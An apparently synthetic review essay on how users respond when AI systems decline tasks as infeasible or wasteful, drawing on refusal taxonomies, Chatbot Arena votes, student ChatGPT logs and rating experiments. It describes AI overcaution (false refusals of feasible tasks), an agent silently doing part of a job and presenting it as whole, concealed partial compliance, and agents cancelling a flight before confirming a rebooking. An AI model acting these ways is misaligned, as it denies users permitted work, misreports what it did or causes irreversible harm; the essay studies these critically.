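# How users respond when AI systems decline tasks as infeasible or wasteful

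## Refusals on grounds of feasibility or waste, and how people can respond

Automated systems sometimes decline people's requests. These systems include chatbots, robots, software agents that carry out tasks on a computer, hospital prescribing software, and the schedulers that divide a large computer's time among its users. Most public argument about refusal concerns dangerous or improper requests, but a system may also decline because it cannot do the task, or because the result would not be worth the money, time or energy required. Such a refusal helps only if the system's judgement is sound and the person who made the request heeds it.

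Studies of chatbots mostly record opinions, such as how people rate a refusal they read. Hospitals, insurers and computing centres hold logs of what people do after a refusal. A person may resent a refusal and still comply with it, so opinions and behaviour can differ.

Suppose the manager of an apartment building asks an AI agent to transcribe three years of recordings from the lobby intercom to find out who took a missing parcel. The agent might decline because the intercom stores pictures without sound, because the transcription would use $600 of computing when the parcel held a $20 kettle, or because the recordings contain tenants' private conversations. The manager gets no transcript in any of these cases, but she can dispute different things. In the first case she can dispute whether the files lack sound, in the second whether the transcript is worth the cost, which she may think is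 her decision, and in the third the rule about privacy.

The answer about missing sound is a feasibility refusal, in which the system declines because it judges that it cannot do the task, or that nobody can. The answer about the kettle is a waste refusal, in which the system judges that the result is not worth the money, time, energy or computing. The answer about privacy is a harm refusal. If the sound files were in another folder, the agent has made a false refusal, declining a task that was feasible and worth doing. An agent that offers to run the job overnight at a cheaper rate is deferring the request, not refusing it. An agent that transcribes only the last month and presents it as the whole is making a silent reduction, and the manager may never learn that there was anything to dispute.

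Researchers who classify chatbot refusals have rarely treated waste as a category. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum and colleagues, 2024) divides refusals in public datasets into the two groups in its title. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts refusals by the reason given: none, lack of capacity, the developer's policy, or ethics. A refusal such as "Not worth $600" fits none of these categories well. Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 language models, and 70% of the refusals cited ethics while 1% cited capacity. Because the prompts were chosen for their harmfulness, these figures are weak evidence of how often chatbots cite inability when a request is harmless. Drawing on research into human excuses, Li and colleagues note that "I can't" places responsibility on the speaker, "I'm not allowed to" places it on an outside authority, and "that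 would be wrong" places it on the person who asked. They suspect that the choice of reason affects whether users revise a request, reword it or lose trust, but they analysed the models' words and did not study users' reactions.

### Ways of responding

The manager can accept the refusal, which means acting as if it were right, and still continue the conversation. In *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues regard "no" as the usual way in which people working together discover a misunderstanding. They rewrite a scene from Isaac Asimov in which a robot gets stuck while fetching selenium from a volcanic area. In their version, the robot declines at the outset and explains why, and the engineer accepts the refusal and names other sectors where it can find selenium.

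The user can also override the refusal through an option the system provides, such as a button marked "run it anyway". A soft stop is a warning she can dismiss, so it allows an override. A hard stop is a block she cannot lift alone, though she may be able to appeal to someone else. A workaround gets the result in a way the system's designers did not intend. For example, she might tell the agent that the parcel held jewellery, split the job into 36 monthly requests, or take the recordings to a different company's agent. She may also abandon the task or stop using the agent altogether. Abandonment is easy to mistake for acceptance in a log, because both may appear as a refusal followed by silence. A workaround that uses another system can look the same.

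### How a machine can decide to decline

Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, takes as the starting point for work on machines that override instructions a short paper by two roboticists at Tufts University. In it, Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, list the conditions that a robot should check before it adopts a command to do X:

1. Knowledge: does it know how to do X?
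2. Capacity: is it physically able to do X now, and is it normally able to?
3. Goal priority and timing: can it do X right now?
4. Social role and obligation: does its role oblige it to do X?
5. Normative permissibility: would doing X violate a principle?

The formal rule for obligation and permissibility is obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ), meaning that agent α adopts φ as a goal if it is obliged to bring φ about and is not permitted to leave φ undone. Danger is one ground for such permission. The working program runs its checks in a slightly different order from the list. It checks that the utterance is a command, looks for a stored plan, and applies the rule about obligation and permission. It then submits the goal to see whether it fails, so some incapacities are discovered only when the agent tries the task.

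In one demonstration, a robot first reported a judgement about risk as an inability. A person told a small humanoid robot standing near the edge of a surface to walk forward. The command passed the early checks, but the walking routine switched on the robot's sonar, which detected nothing to stand on. The robot replied that it could not comply because there was no support ahead. When the person repeated the command, the missing support was already in the robot's store of beliefs, so the safety rule stopped the goal earlier and the robot replied that walking would be unsafe. The person then promised to catch it. The safety rule allowed for exceptions, so the robot agreed, and it walked at the next command. It had been physically able to walk throughout, and the person could address the risk because the robot had given its reason. This was a staged proof of concept with partly hand-written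 explanations, so it shows how a person can respond to a refusal but doesn't establish how users generally do.

None of the five conditions covers whether X is worth doing. A later scheme in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. The machine checks whether a request is feasible, then safe, then consistent with norms, then efficient. Slavkovik and colleagues criticize Briggs and Scheutz for overlooking requests that conflict with a robot's own schedule. This seems a little unfair, since one of the five conditions concerns priority and timing, although as worded it covers only whether the robot can act now, not whether it has something better to do.

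Slavkovik and colleagues hold that a refusal must come with reasons, and that people should sometimes have the last word. Their position paper sets out when:

| Ground for the refusal | May the user override it? |
| --- | --- |
| Not feasible | No |
| Unsafe for the user | Yes |
| Unsafe for the environment, including bystanders | No |
| Unsafe for the machine | In an emergency |
| Unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
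| Not efficient | In an emergency |

To override a refusal, the user must show that she has the authority and accept liability for what follows. If the refusal was over a breach of norms, she must also justify her request. "Efficient" here means something narrower than "not wasteful". In the example, a cleaning robot leaves a spill because another robot is scheduled to clean that floor later in the day, which is closer to deferring the task than refusing it. Still, a waste refusal could only fall under the entry on efficiency, which would leave the manager in the kettle example without recourse.

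The "no" beside feasibility assumes that the machine is right. If it is, as when a robot's battery is empty, the robot will not fetch a sandwich however firmly its owner insists. But the same paper accepts that autonomous machines are sometimes wrong. In another of its examples, the robot declines on the grounds that the kitchen contains no food. There may be bread in a tin that the robot does not recognise, and an owner who can see the tin needs some way to make the robot try again.

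A task can be infeasible for several reasons. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether AI agents refrain from acting when they should, distinguishes between requests with conflicting constraints, cases where the agent lacks a necessary tool, and cases where a tool fails during the work. Insisting won't resolve conflicting constraints, but someone can supply a missing tool, and a failed one may work ten minutes later. In 97 of the study's 263 pairs of tasks, the reason to stop appears only after the agent has begun using its tools, so an agent that judges feasibility in advance will sometimes lack the evidence. However, starting a task can also do harm. In the study, some agents cancelled a traveller's flight and only then found that they could not rebook it.

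Slavkovik and colleagues require every feasibility refusal to include a trace of what the machine attempted and observed. For example, an owner who reads that a robot searched the fridge and two cupboards knows where to send it next. A system that declines without trying has no such trace, and a flat "no" is hardest to defend in that case. A better requirement would let the user order an attempt wherever the consequences of failure are minor and reversible.

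### Right and wrong refusals

Since a refusal can be right or wrong, and the user can accept or override it, there are four outcomes.

| | User accepts | User overrides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal right | A futile or wasteful attempt avoided | Effort spent for nothing, or for too little |
| Refusal wrong | A good result lost | The system's mistake corrected |

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI advice, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. The override rate alone doesn't show how often either occurs. If 10 of 100 refusals are wrong and users override 10, they may have caught every mistake, or they may have overridden 10 sound refusals and accepted all the wrong ones. Similarly, *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*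 (2022) notes that if an AI's advice is right two thirds of the time and people follow it two thirds of the time, their joint accuracy can be anything from 33.3% to 100%.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right on exactly 75% of the listings. The AI gave advice rather than refusing tasks, but the experiment recorded actual choices, and people can likewise accept or override a refusal, rightly or wrongly. Participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, wrongly in 20.8% and rightly in 9.7%. About 32% of the advice they rejected was therefore bad, compared with 25% of all the advice, which is not much better than rejecting at random. Some participants saw only the AI's verdict, while others also saw separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications, with explanations.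 The fuller display reduced overrides from 35.1% of trials to 25.9%. It also raised the share of correct final decisions from 61.8% to 66.9%, because participants agreed more often with an AI that was usually right. But they rejected less of the bad advice, 35.4% compared with 43.8%, which the override rate alone would not show.

A high override rate can be just as misleading. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) reviewed the records behind 382 drug alerts in the emergency department of a Seoul hospital. The alerts were lines of text that doctors could ignore without giving a reason. Doctors overrode 92.9% of them, and the reviewers judged 340 of those 355 overrides justified because the alerts did not suit the patient. The other 15 overrides were of appropriate alerts. Doctors followed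 13 appropriate alerts and 8 inappropriate ones, and the reviewers could not classify the remaining 6. Park and colleagues had picked alerts that doctors frequently overrode, and the reviewers agreed with each other only moderately, so the proportions do not describe drug alerts in general.

The computer logs recorded 182 of the 382 alerts as heeded, but in at least 155 of those cases, the doctor had dropped the order and then entered the same prescription again within 48 hours.

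### When overriding pays

A user can have good reason to override a refusal even if she knows the system is usually right. Let p be the probability that the refusal is wrong, meaning that an attempt would succeed. Let V be the value of success to her, and c the value of what she gives up to make the attempt. Overriding is worthwhile on average when pV is greater than c.

The numbers in this example are invented. If p = 0.1, V = 100 and c = 5, an attempt returns 10 on average and uses 5, so the user should override the refusal even though it is right nine times in ten. Accepting would be the better choice only if the system were right more than 95% of the time. The result changes if failure causes further harm, as with the cancelled flight. If each failed attempt also loses 10, the average gain of 5 becomes a loss of 4.

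Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, used similar reasoning to defend computer users who ignore security advice. If an attack strikes 1% of users a year and each victim loses ten hours, a precaution that takes every user more than about one second a day wastes more time than the attack does. Herley estimated the time and money involved but did not observe what users were thinking. He also noted that in online banking, the banks absorbed nearly all the direct losses, while users bore the effort of following the advice.

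By contrast, overriding a waste refusal often uses mostly other people's resources. Suppose p is still 0.1 and V is still 100, but the attempt takes resources worth 30, of which 2 come from the user and 28 from other people, such as her employer or others waiting for the same computer. Her average gain from overriding is 10 − 2 = 8, while the average gain for everyone together is 10 − 30 = −20. Overriding benefits her on average whenever the chance of success exceeds 2%, but it benefits the group only when the chance exceeds 30%.

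Often the task would certainly succeed, and the dispute is only about whether it is worth doing. A certain result worth 10 to the user gives the same figures, a net gain of 8 for her and a net loss of 20 for everyone combined. The system can then prove to her that the job is wasteful without giving her any reason of her own to stop. Removing the override button does not settle the matter, because she still stands to gain 8. Any workaround that takes less than 8 in time and trouble remains worth her while, including a false statement about what was in the parcel.

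## How chatbot users rate "I can't" answers in votes and conversation logs

On the website Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), visitors type a prompt, read answers from two language models, and vote for the better one or declare a tie. Some answers are refusals, so the votes show how people rate "I can't" against the other model's answer. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, started with 57,477 pairs of answers and kept the 49,938 in which the user had sent only one prompt, because users in longer conversations might already be rewording a declined request. The votes record users' opinions of the answers but not what users did next.

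Pasch sorts refusals by the reason the model gives. Ethical refusals are harm refusals, in which the model cites safety, law or propriety. In technical refusals, the model cites its own limits, as when a model asked for the current gold price replies that it has no access to real-time data. Pasch classes disclaimers separately. In these, the model states a reservation but attempts the task anyway, for example by warning that it can't be sure of Real Madrid's line-up for the weekend and then suggesting a likely one. Like most such schemes, Pasch's has no category for refusals of tasks as wasteful.

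To find refusals among nearly 100,000 answers, Pasch searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "as an AI model". The search found about 6,700 pairs of answers, and Pasch labelled 1,750 of these pairs (3,500 answers) by hand. Pasch then trained RoBERTa, a language model often used to classify text, to reproduce the labels, and it correctly classified 88% of the labelled answers held back for testing. That accuracy may not hold for the whole dataset, because 87% of all answers were normal ones, compared with only 41% of the labelled answers. If the classifier mistook 1% of the 87,000 normal answers for technical refusals, these mistakes would make up more than a quarter of that category and would raise its win rate. Answers without any of the phrases Pasch searched for are presumably easier to classify, so the real error may be smaller.

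| Type of answer | Number | Won | Lost | Tied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 87,054 | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5,730 | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1,235 | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Normal answers have a win rate of only 36% because a tie counts as a win for neither side. If 31% of votes were ties, two equally good answers would each win 34.5% of the time. Normal answers do slightly better because some of their opponents are refusals. With ties left out, normal answers won 52% of their contests, technical refusals 26% and ethical refusals 14%.

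Refusals won even less often against normal answers, with technical refusals winning 13% of the time and ethical refusals 4%. Technical disclaimers won 25% of the time against normal answers, so voters seem to value an attempt even when it comes with a warning. Some of the difference between disclaimers and refusals probably comes from the prompts, since a model is more likely to attempt a task it can partly do.

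### Whether people forgive "can't" more than "won't"

Pasch concludes that users find technical refusals more understandable, whereas an ethical refusal can feel like a judgement on the person asking. Ethical refusals still do worse than technical ones after Pasch controls for the models, the length of their answers, and how closely the wording matched the prompt. With those controls, a technical refusal lowers the chance of winning by 21 percentage points and an ethical refusal by 37.

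However, the two groups of refusals differ in more than the reason given. The technical group includes refusals for lack of information as well as lack of ability, such as being unable to run code. Users can fix only the first kind, for example by pasting in an essay they forgot to include, which takes seconds. Pasch also counted refusals with both ethical and technical reasons as ethical, so the ethical group includes some "I can't" answers.

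Ethical and technical refusals also came in response to different prompts, since refusals weren't randomly assigned. OpenAI's moderation filter, which Pasch used to measure prompt sensitivity, did not flag 70% of the prompts that drew ethical refusals. Many of these were harmless or borderline requests, such as lighthearted jokes or help with cheating in a video game. Ethical refusals won 7% of the time on unflagged prompts and 11% on flagged ones. On the 443 prompts flagged for illicit activity, they won 15% of the time, almost the same rate as technical refusals overall. Voters may therefore be punishing refusals that look mistaken, and "won't" may look mistaken more often than "can't". But 51% of the votes on the illicit prompts were ties, probably in part because the other model had refused too, so the win rates are hard to compare.

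A companion study, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025), had two language models judge the same pairs. With fewer controls than in the main study, a technical refusal lowered the win rate by 20 points both among human voters and when OpenAI's GPT-4o was the judge. An ethical refusal lowered it by 32 points among human voters but only 12 with GPT-4o. This would fit the idea that people especially dislike ethical refusals better than the idea that they especially tolerate technical ones. But GPT-4o is not a neutral standard. Pasch suspects that safety training makes such models favour ethical refusals, and the other judge, Meta's Llama 3 70B, penalised technical refusals by 29 points, more than people did.

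The wording of the refusal made a modest difference. Among technical refusals, a one-standard-deviation increase in similarity to the prompt was associated with a win rate 2.5 points higher, while length had no clear effect. Among ethical refusals, a one-standard-deviation increase in length was associated with a win rate 9 points higher. Perhaps a long explanation of why a model lacks live data doesn't help someone who wants the gold price, whereas a long ethical refusal may include reasons or a usable alternative. But similarity and length are crude measures of what a refusal says, and only experiments that vary the wording of refusals to the same request can separate these effects.

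The votes are also old, and chatbots that can search the web now answer many of the questions these models declined for lack of current information. A user who reads "I can't" today may be asking for something harder, or may have more reason to doubt the refusal. It is unclear whether this would raise or lower the ratings.

Arena voters always saw a second answer, so they lost very little when one model refused, and they naturally compared the refusal with an answer they could use. Someone using a single chatbot has no second answer. The 13% win rate shows how seldom people prefer a technical refusal to a normal answer, but it doesn't show how many would accept the refusal if it were the only response they got.

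A model can lose votes for refusing and still keep its users. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) fitted a discrete choice model to votes from the same platform. This method uses people's choices to infer how much they value each feature of the options, here including answer quality and the possibility of a refusal. The study used risky prompts, so its results concern harm refusals, not inability. Proprietary models refused more often than open-source ones but gave better answers and kept larger market shares. Their stricter policies left room for weaker open-source models to compete for the risky prompts. If inability worked the same way, users might take a request their usual chatbot can't handle to a competitor but keep using their usual one for everything else. Votes on single prompts cannot confirm this because they don't show what the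 same user does over time.

### What students did after a refusal

Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied students' behaviour over time in *How students (really) use ChatGPT*. They paid 36 undergraduates at a public university in the northeastern United States $10 each to donate their complete ChatGPT histories, which contained 10,536 messages from between December 2022 and January 2024. Two researchers read 1,882 of the messages and developed 42 categories, which GPT-4o then applied to the whole collection.

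One category, "stated limitations", covers replies in which ChatGPT says it cannot do something. These made up 32% of the replies coded for how ChatGPT behaved, which were 22% of all labelled turns, so about 7% of the total. Most of the examples are feasibility refusals, such as having no web access or being unable to run a program. But the category also includes policy refusals and replies that ask for missing material, including one in which ChatGPT could not assess an essay it had not received, so it mixes even more kinds of refusal than Pasch's technical group.

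Some students reworded the request. One asked ChatGPT to answer an interview question about why "you" were qualified to be a community assistant in a residential building. ChatGPT read the question literally and replied that it had no personal qualifications or experiences. The student then took two more turns to get a sample response, first asking how to answer the question, which produced an outline, and then asking for a sample. The student probably wanted this kind of help from the start, and ChatGPT could have given it.

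Another student asked ChatGPT to compare two pages from a colouring book. ChatGPT said it could not see the images, the student replied "dumbass", and the conversation ended. Ammari and colleagues give these cases as illustrations and do not count how many students responded in each way.

To test whether refusals were associated with changes in later use, a regression predicted each student's number of interactions with ChatGPT in a given week from the types of message in the previous week. An increase of one standard deviation in stated limitations was associated with about 12 fewer interactions the following week. The same increase in wrong or inconsistent answers was associated with about 9 fewer, and in apologies where ChatGPT admitted a mistake, with about 31 more.

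A second analysis, of how long students kept using ChatGPT, linked stated limitations to a lower risk of stopping at any given time (hazard ratio 0.03, where values below 1 mean lower risk). At face value, students who met more refusals used ChatGPT less the next week but kept using it for longer. Ammari and colleagues suggest both results could be true, because students who reworded their requests stayed while others left.

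That explanation relies heavily on a fragile model. The model estimated the effects of 23 variables from 36 students, and fitting too many variables to too few people often produces ratios as extreme as 0.03. It also treated the last message in a donated history as the point when the student stopped using ChatGPT, although some students may have continued after donating. Someone who uses a chatbot for longer also has more chances to meet a refusal, which could produce the association even if refusals had no effect on whether people stayed. The weekly regression avoids some of these problems, but a heavy assignment could still affect both what students asked in one week and how much they used ChatGPT in the next.

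### Whether it helps to see a refusal coming

Ammari and colleagues also conclude that students react no better to a failure they expect than to one that surprises them. They reason that students soon learn when ChatGPT will state a limitation and roughly how it will word it, whereas wrong answers come unexpectedly. Use fell more in the week after a stated limitation (by 12 interactions) than in the week after a wrong answer (by 9). They infer that making a refusal predictable does not prevent it from harming later use.

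But this compares refusals with wrong answers, not expected refusals with unexpected ones, and wrong answers differ from refusals in other ways that could matter just as much. A wrong answer may still contain something useful. Ammari and colleagues also stress that students can challenge an error and receive an apology with a correction, but must find their own way around a stated limitation. If they are right, expected refusals might still be easier to take than unexpected ones, with both doing more damage than a correctable mistake. The researchers also used students' next messages to infer what they had expected, rather than asking them.

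The categories also overlap. In one of the study's examples of an apology, ChatGPT apologises for the confusion and then explains that it cannot provide citations because it has no web access. Each message received only one label, so an "I'm sorry, I can't" could count as an apology, the category with the most favourable association, or fall into a category with an unfavourable one. The contrast between apologies and refusals is therefore weaker evidence than the size of the coefficients suggests.

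### Correct refusals and tasks finished elsewhere

Neither Pasch nor Ammari and colleagues checked systematically whether the refusals were right. Suppose two models without web access are asked for today's gold price. One says it has no live data, and the other invents a plausible figure. A voter who doesn't look up the price may well choose the invented figure. In the experiment reported in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were indeed more satisfied with hallucinations (made-up answers) than with refusals. A low win rate for technical refusals could therefore come from models declining tasks they could do, from voters preferring made-up answers, or from both.

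Conversation logs can show that a refusal was mistaken, but only if the student keeps trying with the same system and succeeds, as when ChatGPT wrote the interview answer after two more tries. The student with the colouring book may have finished the comparison elsewhere or dropped it, and the ChatGPT history cannot show which.

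## Experiments on how chatbots word and explain a refusal

In an experiment, unlike in the Chatbot Arena votes, researchers can keep the request the same and change only the reply. In most of these experiments, people rated prepared refusals, which measures their opinions rather than their behavior. Two related studies of wrong advice from an AI recorded what people did.

Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024), in *As an AI language model, I cannot*, compared four styles of refusal in two studies, one on refusals that cite technical limits and the other on refusals that cite social policy. The styles were a baseline (a brief refusal with no reason), factual, diverting (steering the user towards something else) and opinionated. Participants found the baseline refusals significantly more frustrating, and also less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked the diverting style. Because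 each study covered only one kind of reason, the design is better suited to comparing styles than to testing whether people prefer "I can't" to "I'm not allowed to". The baseline refusals were both short and unexplained, so participants may have disliked them partly because they were curt.

### Preferring a false answer to none

Nahar, Lee and colleagues isolated the effect of giving a reason more cleanly in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, because their explanations added only five to seven words. In February 2026, they showed 599 US adults 18 questions each and an AI's reply to each question. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and included whether you should wash chicken before cooking it and what happens if you swallow gum. The researchers prepared a true answer, a believable false answer and a refusal for each question, and showed each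 participant one of the three.

One group saw no refusals, two groups saw two, and two groups saw four. Half of the remaining replies were true and half were false. The refusals used the words "I'm unable to answer that question" or "I am unable to answer that question". In each pair of groups that saw the same number of refusals, one group was also given a reason, either that the AI couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5.

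| Refusals among the 18 replies | True answers | False answers | Refusals | All 18 replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.78 | 2.97 | – | 3.38 |
| Two, unexplained | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 | 3.13 |
| Two, explained | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 | 3.21 |
| Four, unexplained | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 | 2.91 |
| Four, explained | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 | 2.98 |

In all four groups that saw refusals, participants preferred false answers to refusals by at least a full point. They also rated the false answers less accurate than the true ones. Nahar and colleagues conclude that people value a definite answer independently of how accurate they think it is.

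It would be a mistake to read this as a preference for answers that people knew to be false.

Participants rated the false answers about 3.1 out of 5 for accuracy on average, and the true ones 3.9, so many must have thought a false answer was at least partly right. Someone who thinks an answer has an even chance of being correct can sensibly prefer it to no answer. The averages don't show how people rated the answers they had confidently identified as wrong.

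Every question had a known answer, so all the refusals were false refusals, and "I couldn't find sufficient relevant information" was a weak excuse for not answering a question about chewing gum. Participants were asked how satisfied they were with "the AI's answer", which invites a low score when there isn't one. The experiment is therefore good evidence about how people rate needless refusals of easy questions. People might rate a refusal more favorably when the task really can't be done.

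### When an explanation helps

An explanation raised satisfaction with rare refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. For frequent refusals, satisfaction rose from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not statistically significant. The difference between these two effects was significant, so explanations may help less when refusals are common. Whether the AI cited missing or conflicting information made no difference, and neither reason included guidance on what the participant should do next.

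The difference is too large for growing impatience after the second refusal to explain all of it. Participants rated each refusal as it appeared, before they knew how many would follow. Suppose those who saw four explained refusals gave the first two an average of 1.91, the same as people who saw only two. Their last two ratings would then have to average 0.92 to bring the overall average down to 1.41, but the scale starts at 1. Chance may have widened the gap. Timing may also have contributed, since four refusals in 18 replies start earlier and come closer together than two.

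Repetition is another possible cause. People in the frequent group read each of the two stock reasons twice, while those in the rare group read each once. The reasons may have lost their effect because they were repeated. If so, explanations could still help a system that refuses often, provided each one was specific to the request. The experiment can't distinguish this from a dislike of frequent refusals themselves.

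Explained refusals also did better on a second measure. At the end of the session, participants rated how far they agreed with six complaints about AI refusals in general, such as that they are frustrating or a sign of failure. Those who had read explained refusals agreed about a third of a point less on a five-point scale, and the difference was about the same whether they had seen two refusals or four. Nahar and colleagues treat this measure as exploratory, but it is some evidence that explanations help even when refusals are frequent.

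For unexplained refusals, frequency made no difference to satisfaction. With scores already around 1.2, however, there was very little room for them to fall.

### Whether refusing makes other answers more credible

Nahar and colleagues tested whether an AI that sometimes refuses to answer seems more credible when it does answer, and found no sign that it does. Participants rated the accuracy of true answers at 3.98 when the system never refused and between 3.86 and 3.92 when it sometimes did. They rated false answers between 3.05 and 3.16 in every group. The refusals did not make the system's other answers seem more confident either.

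But in this experiment the participants would have been wrong to give the system more credit for refusing. Half of its remaining answers were false however often it refused, because the researchers had assigned the refusals without regard to whether its answers would have been true. Participants could partly tell true answers from false ones, so they had some evidence that the refusals weren't a sign of reliability. A system that refused questions it would otherwise have answered wrongly would give users better evidence. They might learn from it over weeks of use, but a session of about 17 minutes is a poor test of whether they would.

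People strongly disliked individual refusals, but refusals did not significantly lower their ratings of the system as a whole. Participants rated it on 12 qualities, including competence and trustworthiness, and on whether they intended to use it again. The system that never refused scored 0.09 points higher on average (confidence interval −0.10 to 0.28).

### Need for cognitive closure

Participants differed in a way this average does not show. Psychologists call a person's desire for definite answers and dislike of ambiguity the "need for cognitive closure". Nahar and colleagues measured it before the task by asking participants how well six statements described them, including "I don't like situations that are uncertain".

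People rated individual refusals a little over 1.9 points less satisfying than answers, whatever their need for closure. The researchers had expected a larger gap among people with a high need. Ratings of the whole system did vary with need for closure. Among people one standard deviation above the average need, the system that never refused scored 3.64, while the systems that refused averaged 3.23. Among people one standard deviation below, the system that never refused scored 3.06 and the others averaged 3.30, but this difference was not significant.

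People with a high need for closure were also worse at telling true answers from false ones. They rated true answers 0.72 points more accurate than false ones, compared with 0.93 points among people with a low need. If a company made its chatbot refuse less often in order to please the users who most disliked refusals, it would expose them to more false answers, which they are less likely to notice. Nahar and colleagues recommend keeping the same standard for answering and giving such users fuller explanations or a clearer next step. The complaints at the end of the session offer some support for this, since explanations reduced them by about half a point among people with a high need for closure and had no significant effect among people with a low need.

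### Giving part of what the user asked for

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested a way of declining that hardly looks like a refusal. The 480 participants each rated eight prepared replies, for a total of 3,840 request-reply pairs. All the refusals were on grounds of harm. Participants read a request along with a motive to imagine as their own, such as wanting classic jokes for a light-hearted coffee-table book or wanting jokes they could reuse to offend people.

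The reply took one of five forms: a bare refusal, a refusal with a reason, a redirection to a related topic, "partial compliance", or a full answer. Partial compliance gives general information on the subject but nothing specific enough to act on. Participants liked full answers best, even when they imagined having a malicious motive. Partial compliance came second, and it lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as a bare refusal did. Refusals with a reason and redirections ranked between partial compliance and bare refusals, with reasons slightly ahead of redirections, especially on transparency.

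Users probably also give bare refusals low ratings when a task is infeasible, since Wester and colleagues found this when the reason was technical. How users would rank the other forms of refusal is less certain. Wester's participants liked being diverted, whereas redirection did slightly worse than a reason in Zheng's study. This may be because a redirection after a harm refusal has to lead away from what the user wanted, while one after a feasibility refusal can lead to another way of getting it, such as a website with live gold prices.

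Partial compliance is the hardest result to apply to infeasible requests. By definition, the reply is deliberately vague and does not disclose that anything is being held back, so the user would get less than she asked for without being told. A user who asks for today's gold price and receives two paragraphs on what moves gold prices may not realise that the chatbot has no live data, and would then have no reason to paste in the figure or look it up elsewhere. Concealment may have some use when the aim is to keep information from a person who might misuse it, but a user with an infeasible request needs to know what is missing.

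The practice of doing the feasible part and labelling the rest as undone could carry over. Zheng and colleagues did not test a labelled version, and some of the appeal of partial compliance may depend on users not being told what was left out. The Chatbot Arena votes are mildly encouraging, since answers that stated a technical reservation but attempted the task won more often than outright refusals.

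In Zheng's study, how well a reply matched participants' expectations explained more of the variation in their ratings than the imagined motive did. A participant who says that a reply met her expectations may mean that she predicted it, or that the model did what she thought it should. In the second case, the match is close to being another measure of satisfaction, so the result may not show that warning people about a system's limits would make its refusals easier to accept.

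### Whether satisfaction is the right measure

A correct refusal can disappoint users and still leave them better off, but satisfaction scores do not measure that benefit. In Nahar's experiment, a rare, explained refusal scored 1.91, while a false answer in the same group scored 2.99. A chatbot designed only to maximize satisfaction scores would therefore guess rather than decline with a reason, even if every guess were wrong.

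Nahar and colleagues see a danger in training models on people's preferences between answers. In their example, someone asks for the capital of Pennsylvania in 1850. If people prefer the wrong answer, "State College", to an admission of uncertainty, the model may learn to guess. However, training does not always reflect users' preferences. Zheng and colleagues examined six models that score replies, including some that developers use in training, and found that they often ranked partial compliance last among the ways of declining, although users liked it best.

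*Know What Not To Know* (Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues, 2023) measured how well people performed after a system declined to help. The 108 participants read short phrases from shoppers' descriptions and decided whether each was about a laptop or a jacket. Simulated software suggested an answer. On ten ambiguous phrases, such as "quality is most important to me no matter what brand", it gave one group the right suggestion, another the wrong one, and the third none. It had told the third group in advance that it could not reach a decision on some phrases.

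| Software's behaviour on ambiguous phrases | Participants' correct decisions | Trustworthiness rating (out of 7) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right suggestion | 76% | 5.78 |
| No suggestion | 69% | 5.72 |
| Wrong suggestion | 42% | 5.88 |

Participants who received no suggestion did far better than those who received a wrong one, but did not rate the software as more trustworthy. Ratings of its competence and performance did not differ significantly either. More than half of the people who received wrong suggestions said the suggestions had not influenced them.

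If the software's suggestion is right with probability q, these results imply that participants will be correct 76q + 42(1 − q) percent of the time. This exceeds 69% only when q is above about 0.79, so the software should not make a suggestion when q is lower. The threshold is rough because the difference between 76% and 69% was not statistically significant. It also depends on how well people do without help. These participants could make a fair guess on their own, but someone who asks a chatbot to translate a letter from a language she can't read would find it much harder to guess what the letter says.

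Wrong answers can also stop people from recognising their own ignorance. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could decline any of them. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. Participants with access to that advice almost never declined. They were right about a third as often as people without AI, and nearly twice as confident. Rewarding accuracy and penalising mistakes made them more cautious, but they still declined far less often than people without AI. Because the advice was deliberately wrong, these figures measure the harm done by bad answers, not the average effect of using AI. The experiments also compared wrong advice with having no AI, which may differ from having an AI that refuses.

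Satisfaction still matters because a user who is annoyed enough by a refusal may put the same question to a chatbot that will guess, and lose the benefit of the first one's caution. The rating experiments could not show whether people do this. Nahar's participants could not reword a question or ask another system, and Zheng's saw only one reply to each request. A better experiment would let people continue after the refusal and record whether they ended up with a correct answer, a false one or none.

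### Refusals that cite cost

None of the refusals in these experiments gave cost as the reason. The reason given in Nahar's study was missing or conflicting information, and in Wester's it was technical limits or policy. The refusals in Zheng's study concerned harm, and Papenmeier's software had failed to reach a decision.

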